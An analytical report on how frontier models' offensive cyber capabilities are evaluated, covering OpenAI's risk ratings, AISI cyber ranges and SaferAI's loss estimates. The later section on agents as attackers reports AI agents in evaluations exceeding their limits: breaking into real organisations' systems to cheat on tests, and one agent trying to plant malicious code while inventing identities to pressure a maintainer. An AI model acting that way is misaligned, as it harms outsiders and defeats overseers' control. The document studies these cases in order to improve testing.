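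OpenAI's framework sets the bar for "severe" harm at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Probably no past cyberattack has reached it, so the company seems to have used the word more loosely in this analysis. The three skills are the ones large attacks have needed so far, but an attack on a new scale might need something else, such as knowledge of how a power station works. Supporters of this view want tests that anticipate unprecedented disasters, but OpenAI based these tests on past attacks.

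GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's mark on all three tests. OpenAI had kept its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag tasks, and on CVE-Bench the new model scored 90% to the old one's 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, so the models differed by about three runs out of 102. By itself, that difference is weak evidence that the new model was more dangerous.

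OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out. Passing all three tests is necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the cyber range had no active defences, while the threshold refers to reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI also acknowledged that capture-the-flag tasks leave out phishing and false identities, which help attackers turn a single exploit into a larger operation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

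The low standard of proof makes sense if severe harm is the concern, because missing a warning could contribute to a disaster, which is worse than adding some extra safeguards and inconveniencing some customers over a false alarm. But the decision is weak evidence about actual risk, because OpenAI would have made it even if the model fell somewhat short of the threshold.

### The Critical decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

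OpenAI's models took about seven months to reach the next level, Critical. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, after more testing, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

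The evidence was much closer to real attacks than it had been in February. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

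Experts at OpenAI also led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a browser attack that took over the host computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

A model can meet the threshold with either zero-day exploits or new strategies for whole attacks, and this evidence mostly concerns exploits. The published examples show that Astra can build them, but show less clearly that it can do so in "many" critical systems, since OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI also loosened the wording slightly, from "without human intervention" in the framework to "without a person guiding each step" in the September announcement, which would allow some human help.

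An outside test supports the same conclusion about Astra's ability, but its evidence on hardened targets is less clear. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to run Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database system and a mobile device. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, Elite. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

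OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". For example, Astra broke a browser's code engine in Irregular's test while the browser's main protective barrier was switched off, but in OpenAI's test it got past that kind of barrier. Irregular's difficulty labels are also imperfect, because both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. The Critical rating is reasonable on OpenAI's evidence, but a stricter reading of "hardened" could have kept Astra at High.

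Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. By the release on September 3, when it published its *Safety overview* (2026), it had also added monitoring of the model's actions and protections against misuse. It initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI gave another Critical rating on November 5, to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) notes that the previous cyber model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. OpenAI said its researchers used the new model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown. These numbers make it much harder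 to dismiss the ability as a few lucky finds, though they come from only one browser and one operating system.

None of these findings measures severe harm directly. To get from a browser exploit to thousands of casualties, an attacker would need a suitable target, a way to cause physical damage and a reason to do it. A test with the industrial security company Dragos came closer to measuring such harm. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), a Dragos executive says a model on a mock power plant network found two zero-days in software for managing the plant's protective equipment. An attacker who knew how to expose that equipment's settings would still need to take further steps to cause a blackout.

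OpenAI's threat model for Astra also includes a case with no human attacker, in which the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI agents had already done this when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built traps to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. A capability score could not have shown this difference, because Astra was the more capable attacker.

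### Harm spread over many victims

Suppose, using invented numbers, that scammers use AI to take $1,000 each from 20 million people a year. The losses would total $20 billion a year and $200 billion over a decade, though no single event would look like a catastrophe. Suppose also that an attack on a power grid would cost $300 billion and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, which averages $1.5 billion a year. The scams would cost about 13 times as much on average, yet an evaluator who chose tests by the worst possible harm would test only for the grid attack.

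Supporters can answer that averages leave out what makes disasters bad. Most households can recover from losing $1,000, but a country that loses power for weeks may also lose water, hospitals and communications, and nobody can compensate the people who die. This is a good reason to give a grid attack more weight than its average cost would justify, but a weaker reason to give the scams no weight, especially if some victims lose their life savings.

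Losses from many separate events can count toward OpenAI's dollar figure. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable does more to exclude fraud, because fraud losses build up slowly and banks, police and customers can react along the way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, likewise defines cyber offense in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and most scams are not sophisticated.

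However, the High level is partly about volume, because OpenAI says that removing bottlenecks could greatly increase the number of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. That concern could apply to fraud, but none of the three tests OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex involves deceiving anyone. The Forum lists as an open question whether developers should count small amounts of help to many novices in the same way as a large amount of help to one attacker.

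Meta answered that question differently. As of February 2026, it still listed widespread economic damage from scaled fraud and scams as Cyber 3, alongside zero-days and the takeover of corporate networks. The view that tests should follow the worst harm can therefore include dispersed losses, if a developer adds them up before comparing them with its threshold. To test for Cyber 3, Meta would need to know whether a model can keep many victims engaged through long conversations, and whether the scammers could collect and launder what the victims paid. It would also have to say how much damage counts as "widespread".

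### Whether other institutions can handle ordinary crime

One argument for testing for the worst harms is that institutions already deal with ordinary crime. Banks reverse payments, email companies filter messages, and police investigate gangs. They can also learn from each case, whereas a first catastrophic attack might leave no chance to learn. On this argument, developers should focus their limited testing on harms that nobody else is equipped to stop.

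The defence has some support. In the mule studies, US banks made it hard for thieves to keep what they took. A developer also has limited power over fraud if a criminal who is refused help with a false invoice can write it with a freely available model.

But institutions built for today's volume of crime may not cope with much more. If a bank's staff could investigate 1,000 fraud reports a week and AI raised the number to 5,000, the bank would have to hire, automate or leave most reports unread, and thieves would have more time to move the money. OpenAI assumes in its High level that greater volume can overwhelm defenders, so it would be inconsistent for the company to rely on them to absorb any increase in fraud. Protection is also uneven. In the cases Brian Krebs documented, small businesses had weaker rights to repayment than consumers.

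Institutions also defend against catastrophic attacks. Software companies patch flaws, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began releasing fixes for those that GPT-6 Cyber found. Electricity companies employ security staff. If the existence of defenders excused a developer from testing, it would excuse much of the zero-day testing too. The decision to test should instead depend on whether the defenders can respond in time, which has to be checked separately for each threat.

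A similar dispute arose over persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in the first version of its framework but dropped from the second because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that many problems with persuasive AI need a response from society, but denied that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". The same point applies to fraud, because only the developer can examine a model before its release. Early results would give banks time to prepare.

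The argument from existing institutions is therefore a better reason to respond more mildly to fraud than to skip testing for it. Microsoft's framework already has a place for a milder response, since its Medium level covers models that help low-skilled attackers with phishing and social engineering, well below the level for destructive attacks. A developer whose model reached this level could watch for accounts running scams and warn banks what to expect, without holding back the release as it might for a model that could help black out a city.

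## The view that capability should be tested broadly

Studying attackers' bottlenecks and working back from a disaster both require judging in advance which attacks matter. Supporters of broad testing doubt that anyone can do this reliably. They would measure many abilities in every new model, including some that no attacker seems to want yet, and look for any that are improving quickly.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda want evaluators to study attackers first, but they also state an objection to this position. The objection is that frameworks for assessing risk often miss something important, and an ability that attackers ignore today could become useful after a change in technology or circumstances. For example, suppose an evaluator didn't test phishing while the invented password gang was short of money mules. Once the gang found enough mules, better phishing emails would start to matter, and the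 evaluator would have no results, whereas broad testing would have given an early warning.

Rapid progress makes it riskier to wait for attacks before building tests. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking puzzles used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A good test can take months to build, so an evaluator who starts after the first attacks may finish too late. They would also be unable to measure how fast the ability had grown unless older models were still available to test.

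### The cost of testing everything

Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework probably leaves out important factors, but argue that researchers still have to set priorities because their time is limited, especially if they also want to build defences.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer research on adversarial images as a cautionary example. These are pictures that someone has altered slightly so that an AI system mislabels them. More than 7,700 papers on the subject cite one 2013 study, but they found no documented case of an attacker using the mathematical methods in these papers to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool cameras did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

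The example shows that researchers can spend a decade on an ability that attackers don't use. It is a weaker argument against testing for early warning, because any warning system will cover some threats that never materialize. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also say that the risk from these images may grow as vision models gain control of physical equipment. Researchers could have tracked that risk with a few regular measurements, which would have taken far less work than thousands of papers.

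However, an evaluator who wants breadth still has to pick a sample, and that choice depends on some view of which threats matter. For example, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 questions to test how well chat assistants help attackers. Of these, 23 were about evading defences, for which they counted 457 techniques in ATT&CK, and none were about moving from one machine to another.

### How the UK AI Security Institute tests broadly

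AISI limits the work involved by starting with quick, informal tests. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes two kinds. In open-ended probing, an expert plays an unsophisticated attacker, tells the model what they want to achieve and asks for the steps, then presses for detail wherever an answer looks worrying. In task-based probing, the expert picks a hard hacking task and finds out how much help the model needs to solve it.

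Neither method produces a reliable score. AISI uses them because models improve unevenly, so an expert may think to try something that nobody has built a good automatic test for. A worrying answer can then justify a more rigorous study. This partly addresses the objection about limited resources, since AISI can check many abilities briefly and spend months on only a few.

AISI also runs short hacking tasks at several levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges. Ghanem explains that AISI began building ranges because most capture-the-flag puzzles are unrealistic. They usually involve only Linux servers on a simple network, with few false trails and no monitoring to avoid. Much of the work in a real attack is slow exploration that puzzle designers leave out because human players would find it boring.

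One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier warning of improvement than counting only completed attacks. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and any failure ends the attack. At 90% per step, it would complete all 32 steps about 3% of the time. At 95%, it would succeed about 19% of the time, and at 99%, about 72%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, but the calculation shows how a modest gain in reliability at each step could turn an attack that almost never works into one that usually does.

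By May, a later version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems and never finished the range.

AISI uses its short tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months for the best models, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Starting from one-hour tasks, the best models would reach tasks of about 2.8 hours after a year at the first rate and about 5.9 hours at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability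 advancing?* reports that two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin.

An independent study by Lyptus Research found a similar pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, for tasks that models complete half the time. The two studies are good evidence that models' offensive cyber ability was growing fast, but AISI's early estimates were too low, so anyone who relied on them would have expected more time to prepare.

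AISI's task suite then became too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model can process per task, partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate a trend.

To keep up, AISI built harder ranges. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the hardest so far, a company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

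AISI's Zero Energy test gave little early warning. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. The completion rate jumped from zero to 100% between models, so the test confirmed the ability only after models already had it.

The result is also weaker evidence about real companies than the score suggests. The range had automated protection but no human defenders, AISI had switched off some Windows security features, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.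 But AISI expects that the models can do more than the test showed.

Broad results also help estimate how soon an ability will spread. AISI gives the same kinds of test to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Those released between January and September 2025 lagged the best closed models by 6 to 10 months. AISI measured a smaller gap for two later models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. When a closed model passes a test, defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have before criminals can get the same ability for free.

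Even AISI leaves large gaps in its testing. In 2025, Ghanem said that AISI designed its ranges as if the attacker was already inside the network, because there are many ways to get in. Its cyber team had also cut back on spear phishing trials. Ghanem said the team still considered the risk real but thought the existing evidence was good enough that it could work on something else. AISI had thus set priorities much as Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend.

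### Whether a few tests can stand in for many threats

Broad testing would take much less work if a model's scores on a few tests predicted its scores on the rest. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that such predictions work surprisingly well for general abilities.

One study collected the scores of 77 models on eight common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and similar skills. It used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combined score, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which mainly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

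Ruan and colleagues used the three combined scores to predict how models would do on other tasks. In simplified form, their formula is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the combined scores, and e is a constant of about 2.718. The researchers choose a and the b values to fit the results of models they have already tested. If x rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the success rate goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who tested only the weakest and strongest models would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the underlying scores had risen steadily. The jump on Zero Energy may be an example, but AISI has published results for only three models, too few to draw a curve.

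To check the formula, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and predicted the results of stronger ones. The formula worked on several tasks that other researchers had described as unpredictable. Using only the results of much weaker models, it also predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence. Programming ability counted heavily in both predictions.

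Broad testing has one advantage if most abilities rise together: an evaluator can use cheap general tests to estimate roughly when a model will be able to do something harder, and build the harder test in time. Similar rates of progress in related fields also suggest that abilities rise together. AISI found a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, and got 4.2 months for software tasks using data from METR, a non-profit that measures how well models do software work. But two abilities can grow at the same rate without a model's score on one predicting its score on the other.

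The method has not been shown to work for cyberattacks, because none of the eight tests involves hacking or deceiving anyone. The agent predictions are also weakly tested, since the researchers held back only GPT-4 and Claude 2, the top models, as a check on one set of tasks, and only GPT-4 on the other. The 97% describes variation on those eight tests, so the three scores could miss differences in an ability that none of the tests measures.

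General scores could also badly underestimate the danger from a model with specialised training, such as GPT-6 Cyber. Ruan and colleagues studied models with fairly simple prompting and left extra training for particular tasks to future work.

AISI's results also show how a narrow set of tests can hide differences. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had almost equal, near-perfect scores on the longest of the short tasks. But the newer Mythos checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and was the only one to finish Cooling Tower. With so few attempts, the gap on The Last Ones could be luck, but an evaluator who used only the short tasks would have had no reason to look for a difference.

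A few general tests can therefore tell an evaluator when to look more closely. They can't show which attack will become practical.

### When the agent itself is the attacker

In most threat models, including the OC scale and SaferAI's nine scenarios, the attacker is a person or group that uses AI as a tool. In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools and act over many steps) attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Several of these attacks happened during cyber evaluations.

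*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews two sets of cases from July. One is the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were looking for secret information to help them cheat on their test. In the other, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and disclosed three incidents in which models in a capture-the-flag exercise accessed real organisations' systems. The models' instructions had described the exercise as an offline simulation. Siddik treats the details as preliminary because the accounts come from organisations involved in the incidents.

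AISI had a similar incident that month. It ran 122 tests across seven models between July 25 and 28, and in 10 tests an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI disclosed two more incidents the day AISI's findings made the news, including one in which an agent broke into a real website.

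These cases need a different threat model. The attacker is the agent, its resources are whatever the evaluators gave it, and its aim is to finish the assigned task. The targets are outsiders whose systems seem useful for that task. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's reasons for adoption, such as lower costs or ease of use for beginners, don't help predict such an attack, because no criminal has to decide to adopt anything.

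Broad capability tests had shown that the attacks were possible. In April, AISI had concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. But AISI said that the scale and severity of the agents' actions went beyond what it had expected, according to Panamericana's *IA bajo sospecha*. Shivam notes in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI had tracked cyber capability since 2023 and had never seen an agent target real people in this way.

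Capability tests are a poor way to predict this behaviour because the evaluator tells the model to attack and measures whether it succeeds. Scoring can make the problem worse. An agent that steals a capture-the-flag puzzle's hidden string from a company outside the test gets the same full marks as one that solves the puzzle, while an agent that gives up when the only way forward is an unauthorised attack gets no marks.

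Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Models took unauthorised actions in about 8% of AISI's runs. If a model did so in 8% of its runs, an evaluator who ran it ten times, as AISI did on The Last Ones, would miss the behaviour about 43% of the time (0.92^10). The rate was probably higher than 8% for Mythos 5 and lower for the other models, since Mythos 5 took most of the actions.

### Testing what models choose to do

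To predict such incidents, evaluators have to test what a model does when it could gain something by exceeding its instructions. They can give it a legitimate task in a simulated environment, make an unauthorised attack possible and useful, and count how often the model attempts it.

Astra resisted all the traps OpenAI set for it, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol often did not. But one set of traps is limited evidence, because a model that resists one temptation may give in to another. Evaluators would need to test a model in many different situations before they could call it safe.

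Whether the model believes its target is real also matters. AISI's technical report, which the software developer Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its actions affected real people. In Anthropic's cases, the models had been told that they were in a simulation. A model that attacks a company because it believes the company is fictional has made a different mistake from one that knows the company is real and attacks anyway. Evaluators could separate the two by running the same task twice, once with strong evidence that the target is real and once with strong evidence that it is simulated. The first mistake calls for clearer instructions and better test isolation, while the second is a reason to keep the model away from real systems even when its instructions are clear.

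Anthropic and OpenAI objected that AISI's test did not resemble normal use of their products, because AISI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The objection is a good reason not to apply the 8% figure to ordinary customers. But the risk remains during evaluations, where testers will keep disabling safeguards to measure capability. A test of what models choose to do should therefore cover both normal use and use with safeguards disabled.

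The incidents also show that broad testing can lead to unauthorised actions against outsiders, a drawback that the argument about researchers' time does not cover. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. At the rate AISI observed, about 82 of every 1,000 such runs would include unauthorised actions of this kind. Siddik argues that evaluators should treat the test environment as part of the security problem and check which outside systems an agent could reach before a run starts.

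Capability still affects how much damage a bad choice can do. The attempt to plant malicious code failed because a reviewer spotted it, and an agent that wrote better-disguised code or more persuasive messages might have succeeded. AISI's cyber team had decided to give less attention to persuasion, among other abilities. That decision was reasonable for phishing, where others had already run many trials. But people chose the targets and the goal in those trials, so the results gave little indication of how well an agent could deceive someone it had chosen itself, over several exchanges, to get its own work approved.

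## The view that estimated loss should decide

Researchers who study money mules and those who study blackouts have no common unit for comparing their findings, so supporters of this view propose dollars per year. They would estimate how much each threat costs its victims now and how much AI would add, then use the estimates to decide where testing matters most.

Some industries already manage risk this way. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues want AI developers to be able to set similar limits. They argue that a developer that measures only capability can't tell how much a safeguard reduces risk or whether it is enough. But airlines and regulators spent decades learning from failures, while anyone estimating AI-assisted crime has very little data.

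### Present loss, added loss and worst case

The choice of loss figure matters a great deal, as three threats with invented numbers show.

| Threat | Average loss per year now | Effect of AI | Added loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 billion | Raises the loss by 5% | $150 million |
| B | $1 billion | Raises the loss by 40% | $400 million |
| C | $100 million (a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion) | Triples the chance | $200 million |

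An evaluator who ranked threats by present losses would test A first. Ranking by added losses would put B first, and ranking by the worst single event would put C first.

Added loss is marginal risk expressed in money. It is a better guide for a developer than present loss, because criminals would take most of A's $3 billion whatever the developer did. It also gives C more weight than its present average would, without making the $100 billion the only consideration.

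### How SaferAI calculates a loss

In December 2025, SaferAI published the most detailed attempt so far to estimate such figures for cyberattacks. For each of its nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 200 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success per attempt and $100,000 of damage per success. The yearly loss is $20 million. If AI brings in 20 more attackers and raises the chance of success to 3%, the loss becomes $33 million, so AI adds $13 million.

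The chance of success is itself a product. An attacker has to succeed at every necessary ATT&CK tactic, so the estimators multiply the chances along the chain:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ means that the attacker succeeds at the first tactic, and P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance of succeeding at the second after succeeding at the first. If the chances of success at three tactics are 50%, 40% and 10%, the whole attack succeeds 2% of the time. If AI raises the last chance to 15%, the attack succeeds 3% of the time.

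Ignoring the condition after the vertical bar can make the estimate about ten times too low. For example, if half of all companies are badly defended and fail to stop an attacker 90% of the time at each of five steps, while the other half fail only 10% of the time, the average at each step is 50%. Multiplying the five averages together gives about 3%, but the attacker would succeed at about 30% of companies. This is because the companies that fail to stop the first step are mostly the badly defended ones, which will probably fail to stop the next step too.

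SaferAI's method accounts for this by asking experts to estimate the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did. Experts may not be able to do that reliably in their heads, especially for a tactic that an intruder uses several times in one attack. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar chain but acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages.

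They also show how to handle a step that an attacker can complete in more than one way. If phishing and software flaws both offer a way into a network, the chance of getting in is:

P(entry) = 1 − (1 − P(phishing works)) × (1 − P(flaw works))

If phishing works 20% of the time and exploiting flaws works 30% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time. If AI doubled the success rate of phishing to 40%, the attacker would get in 58% of the time, about a third more often. Measuring only phishing would make the danger appear to have doubled.

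SaferAI's chain also treats each tactic as either a success or a failure, so it can't represent an intruder who steals half the files. In a scenario about criminals who phish for passwords and sell them, Murray and colleagues assume that research on the targets always succeeds. Any help AI gives with research therefore has to be counted in a later step, such as by raising the chance that the recipient clicks. An estimator could easily forget to include that help, even though the Golden Gate Institute for AI considers such research a bottleneck for spear phishing.

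### Choosing scenarios and a starting point

Murray and colleagues started with the attack types in Google DeepMind's study and extended them, because some, such as phishing, are only one step towards a loss. They narrowed the many combinations of attacker, target and method to nine by favouring attacks that had been common in the past, removing unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and keeping only those where they expected AI to give more than a negligible advantage.

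The last rule makes sense for a team with limited time. But if the team had already left out attacks that AI would barely help, it is unsurprising that they found AI increases losses in most of the remaining scenarios.

The team estimated each scenario's baseline loss, meaning the loss without help from AI, from police figures, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from the previous two or three years. One expert reviewed each baseline. They treat those years as nearly free of AI because models were weak, citing GPT-4o, which solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024.

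The method depends most on the success rate of each step in an attack, but these figures hardly exist because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Even the total loss is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate. If AI added 1%, the extra loss would be $5 billion on the larger figure and $166 million on the smaller, so the choice of baseline alone could decide whether a developer with a $1 billion limit passes. Anterola and colleagues have good reason to prefer the larger figure, since many victims never report a crime, but they treat it only as a rough order of magnitude.

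### From test scores to an attacker's chances

The next step is to turn a model's test score into a change in each factor. Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they were multiple-choice or scored by a language model. They found nothing suitable for social engineering, so they used the two hacking benchmarks they had kept, Cybench and BountyBench, as proxies for it.

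The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty. They then asked estimators to imagine an AI that could solve a certain task and every easier one, and to estimate quantities such as the number of attackers and how often each would strike. Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench agent had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. The team added these ranks to get 113, then found how many of the easiest tasks would give nearly the same total (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). They therefore treated the agent as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion is imperfect.

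Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a Delphi study, and nine took part. In a Delphi study, experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor, each participant gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each participant had to supply 50 sets of estimates.

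Their discussion returned to what limits attackers. Some said the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is not technical, and gave the example of the LockBit group, which had asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, published ransomware code. The reply was that a gang needs a name that victims recognise as a credible threat. A hacking benchmark can't settle this disagreement, but the answer directly affects the number of attackers in the formula.

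For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI relied on the five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, the team combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values to see how the results spread. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves any tendency that expert has to guess high or low across all the factors.

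For quantities such as damage, the average depends on the ends of the range as well as the best guess:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If the baseline runs from 0 to 100 with a best guess of 10, the average is about 23. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the best guess to 12, but gives a range of only 8 to 16, the average falls to 12. The estimated loss would drop even though the expert expected AI to help attackers. Narrow ranges helped produce the fall in espionage losses in this way. The simulated experts also thought that the AI of the time might mislead or hinder skilled attackers.

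### What the estimates showed

At the AI level of late 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues estimated significantly higher losses for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

AI raised the chance of success most for three tactics: Execution (running malicious code), Impact (doing the damage, such as encrypting files) and Initial Access (getting into the network). The detailed results add Lateral Movement (moving between machines) and Privilege Escalation (gaining wider access rights). But the pattern varied widely between scenarios, and in some the chance of success at Initial Access fell. Initial Access's place on the list only weakly supports testing phishing in particular, because phishing is just one form of it.

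None of the four factors in the loss formula accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The team calculated each factor's share by comparing the logarithms of the factors' growth. For instance, if AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the chance of success, the loss would rise sixfold, and the chance of success would account for about 61% of the increase (ln 3 ÷ ln 6).

In two pairs of scenarios, the team varied mainly the size of the victim to see whether AI would help attackers move to larger targets. For ransomware, the team found no clear sign of this. For electricity companies, the estimated number of attackers grew more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones.

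The estimated loss grew most in the amateur phishing scenario, in which one person with limited expertise has several days and up to $1,000. The attacker researches a small company or regional bank online, uses phishing to get into a mailbox and alters a genuine invoice so that the payment goes to a false account. Murray and colleagues cite a man who redirected $470,000 by posing as a construction company worker, and a California couple who redirected $2.8 million by changing details on a healthcare insurance invoice. The simulated experts expected AI to help the attacker research people and write personal emails.

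This scenario improves on trials that count clicks because it follows the attack through to a lost payment. But the size of the increase is still a guess by simulated experts. In the one scenario where SaferAI could compare them with human experts, their probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the team multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total loss could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones.

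If the simulated experts' estimates were too low by a similar factor in every scenario, phishing would still come first. Nobody has checked whether the error is similar in the other eight scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which sets out a way to evaluate simulated expert panels, cites an earlier study in which such panels' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, reports that some participants were concerned because the approach is new and unproven, but that there was also strong interest in testing it because human experts are scarce and expensive.

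Human estimates are not a reliable standard either. Experts whose guesses are far from everyone else's should usually give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Small errors also compound when estimators multiply the probabilities of several steps. Someone whose estimate is 10% too high for each of six steps will overestimate the overall chance of success by 77%.

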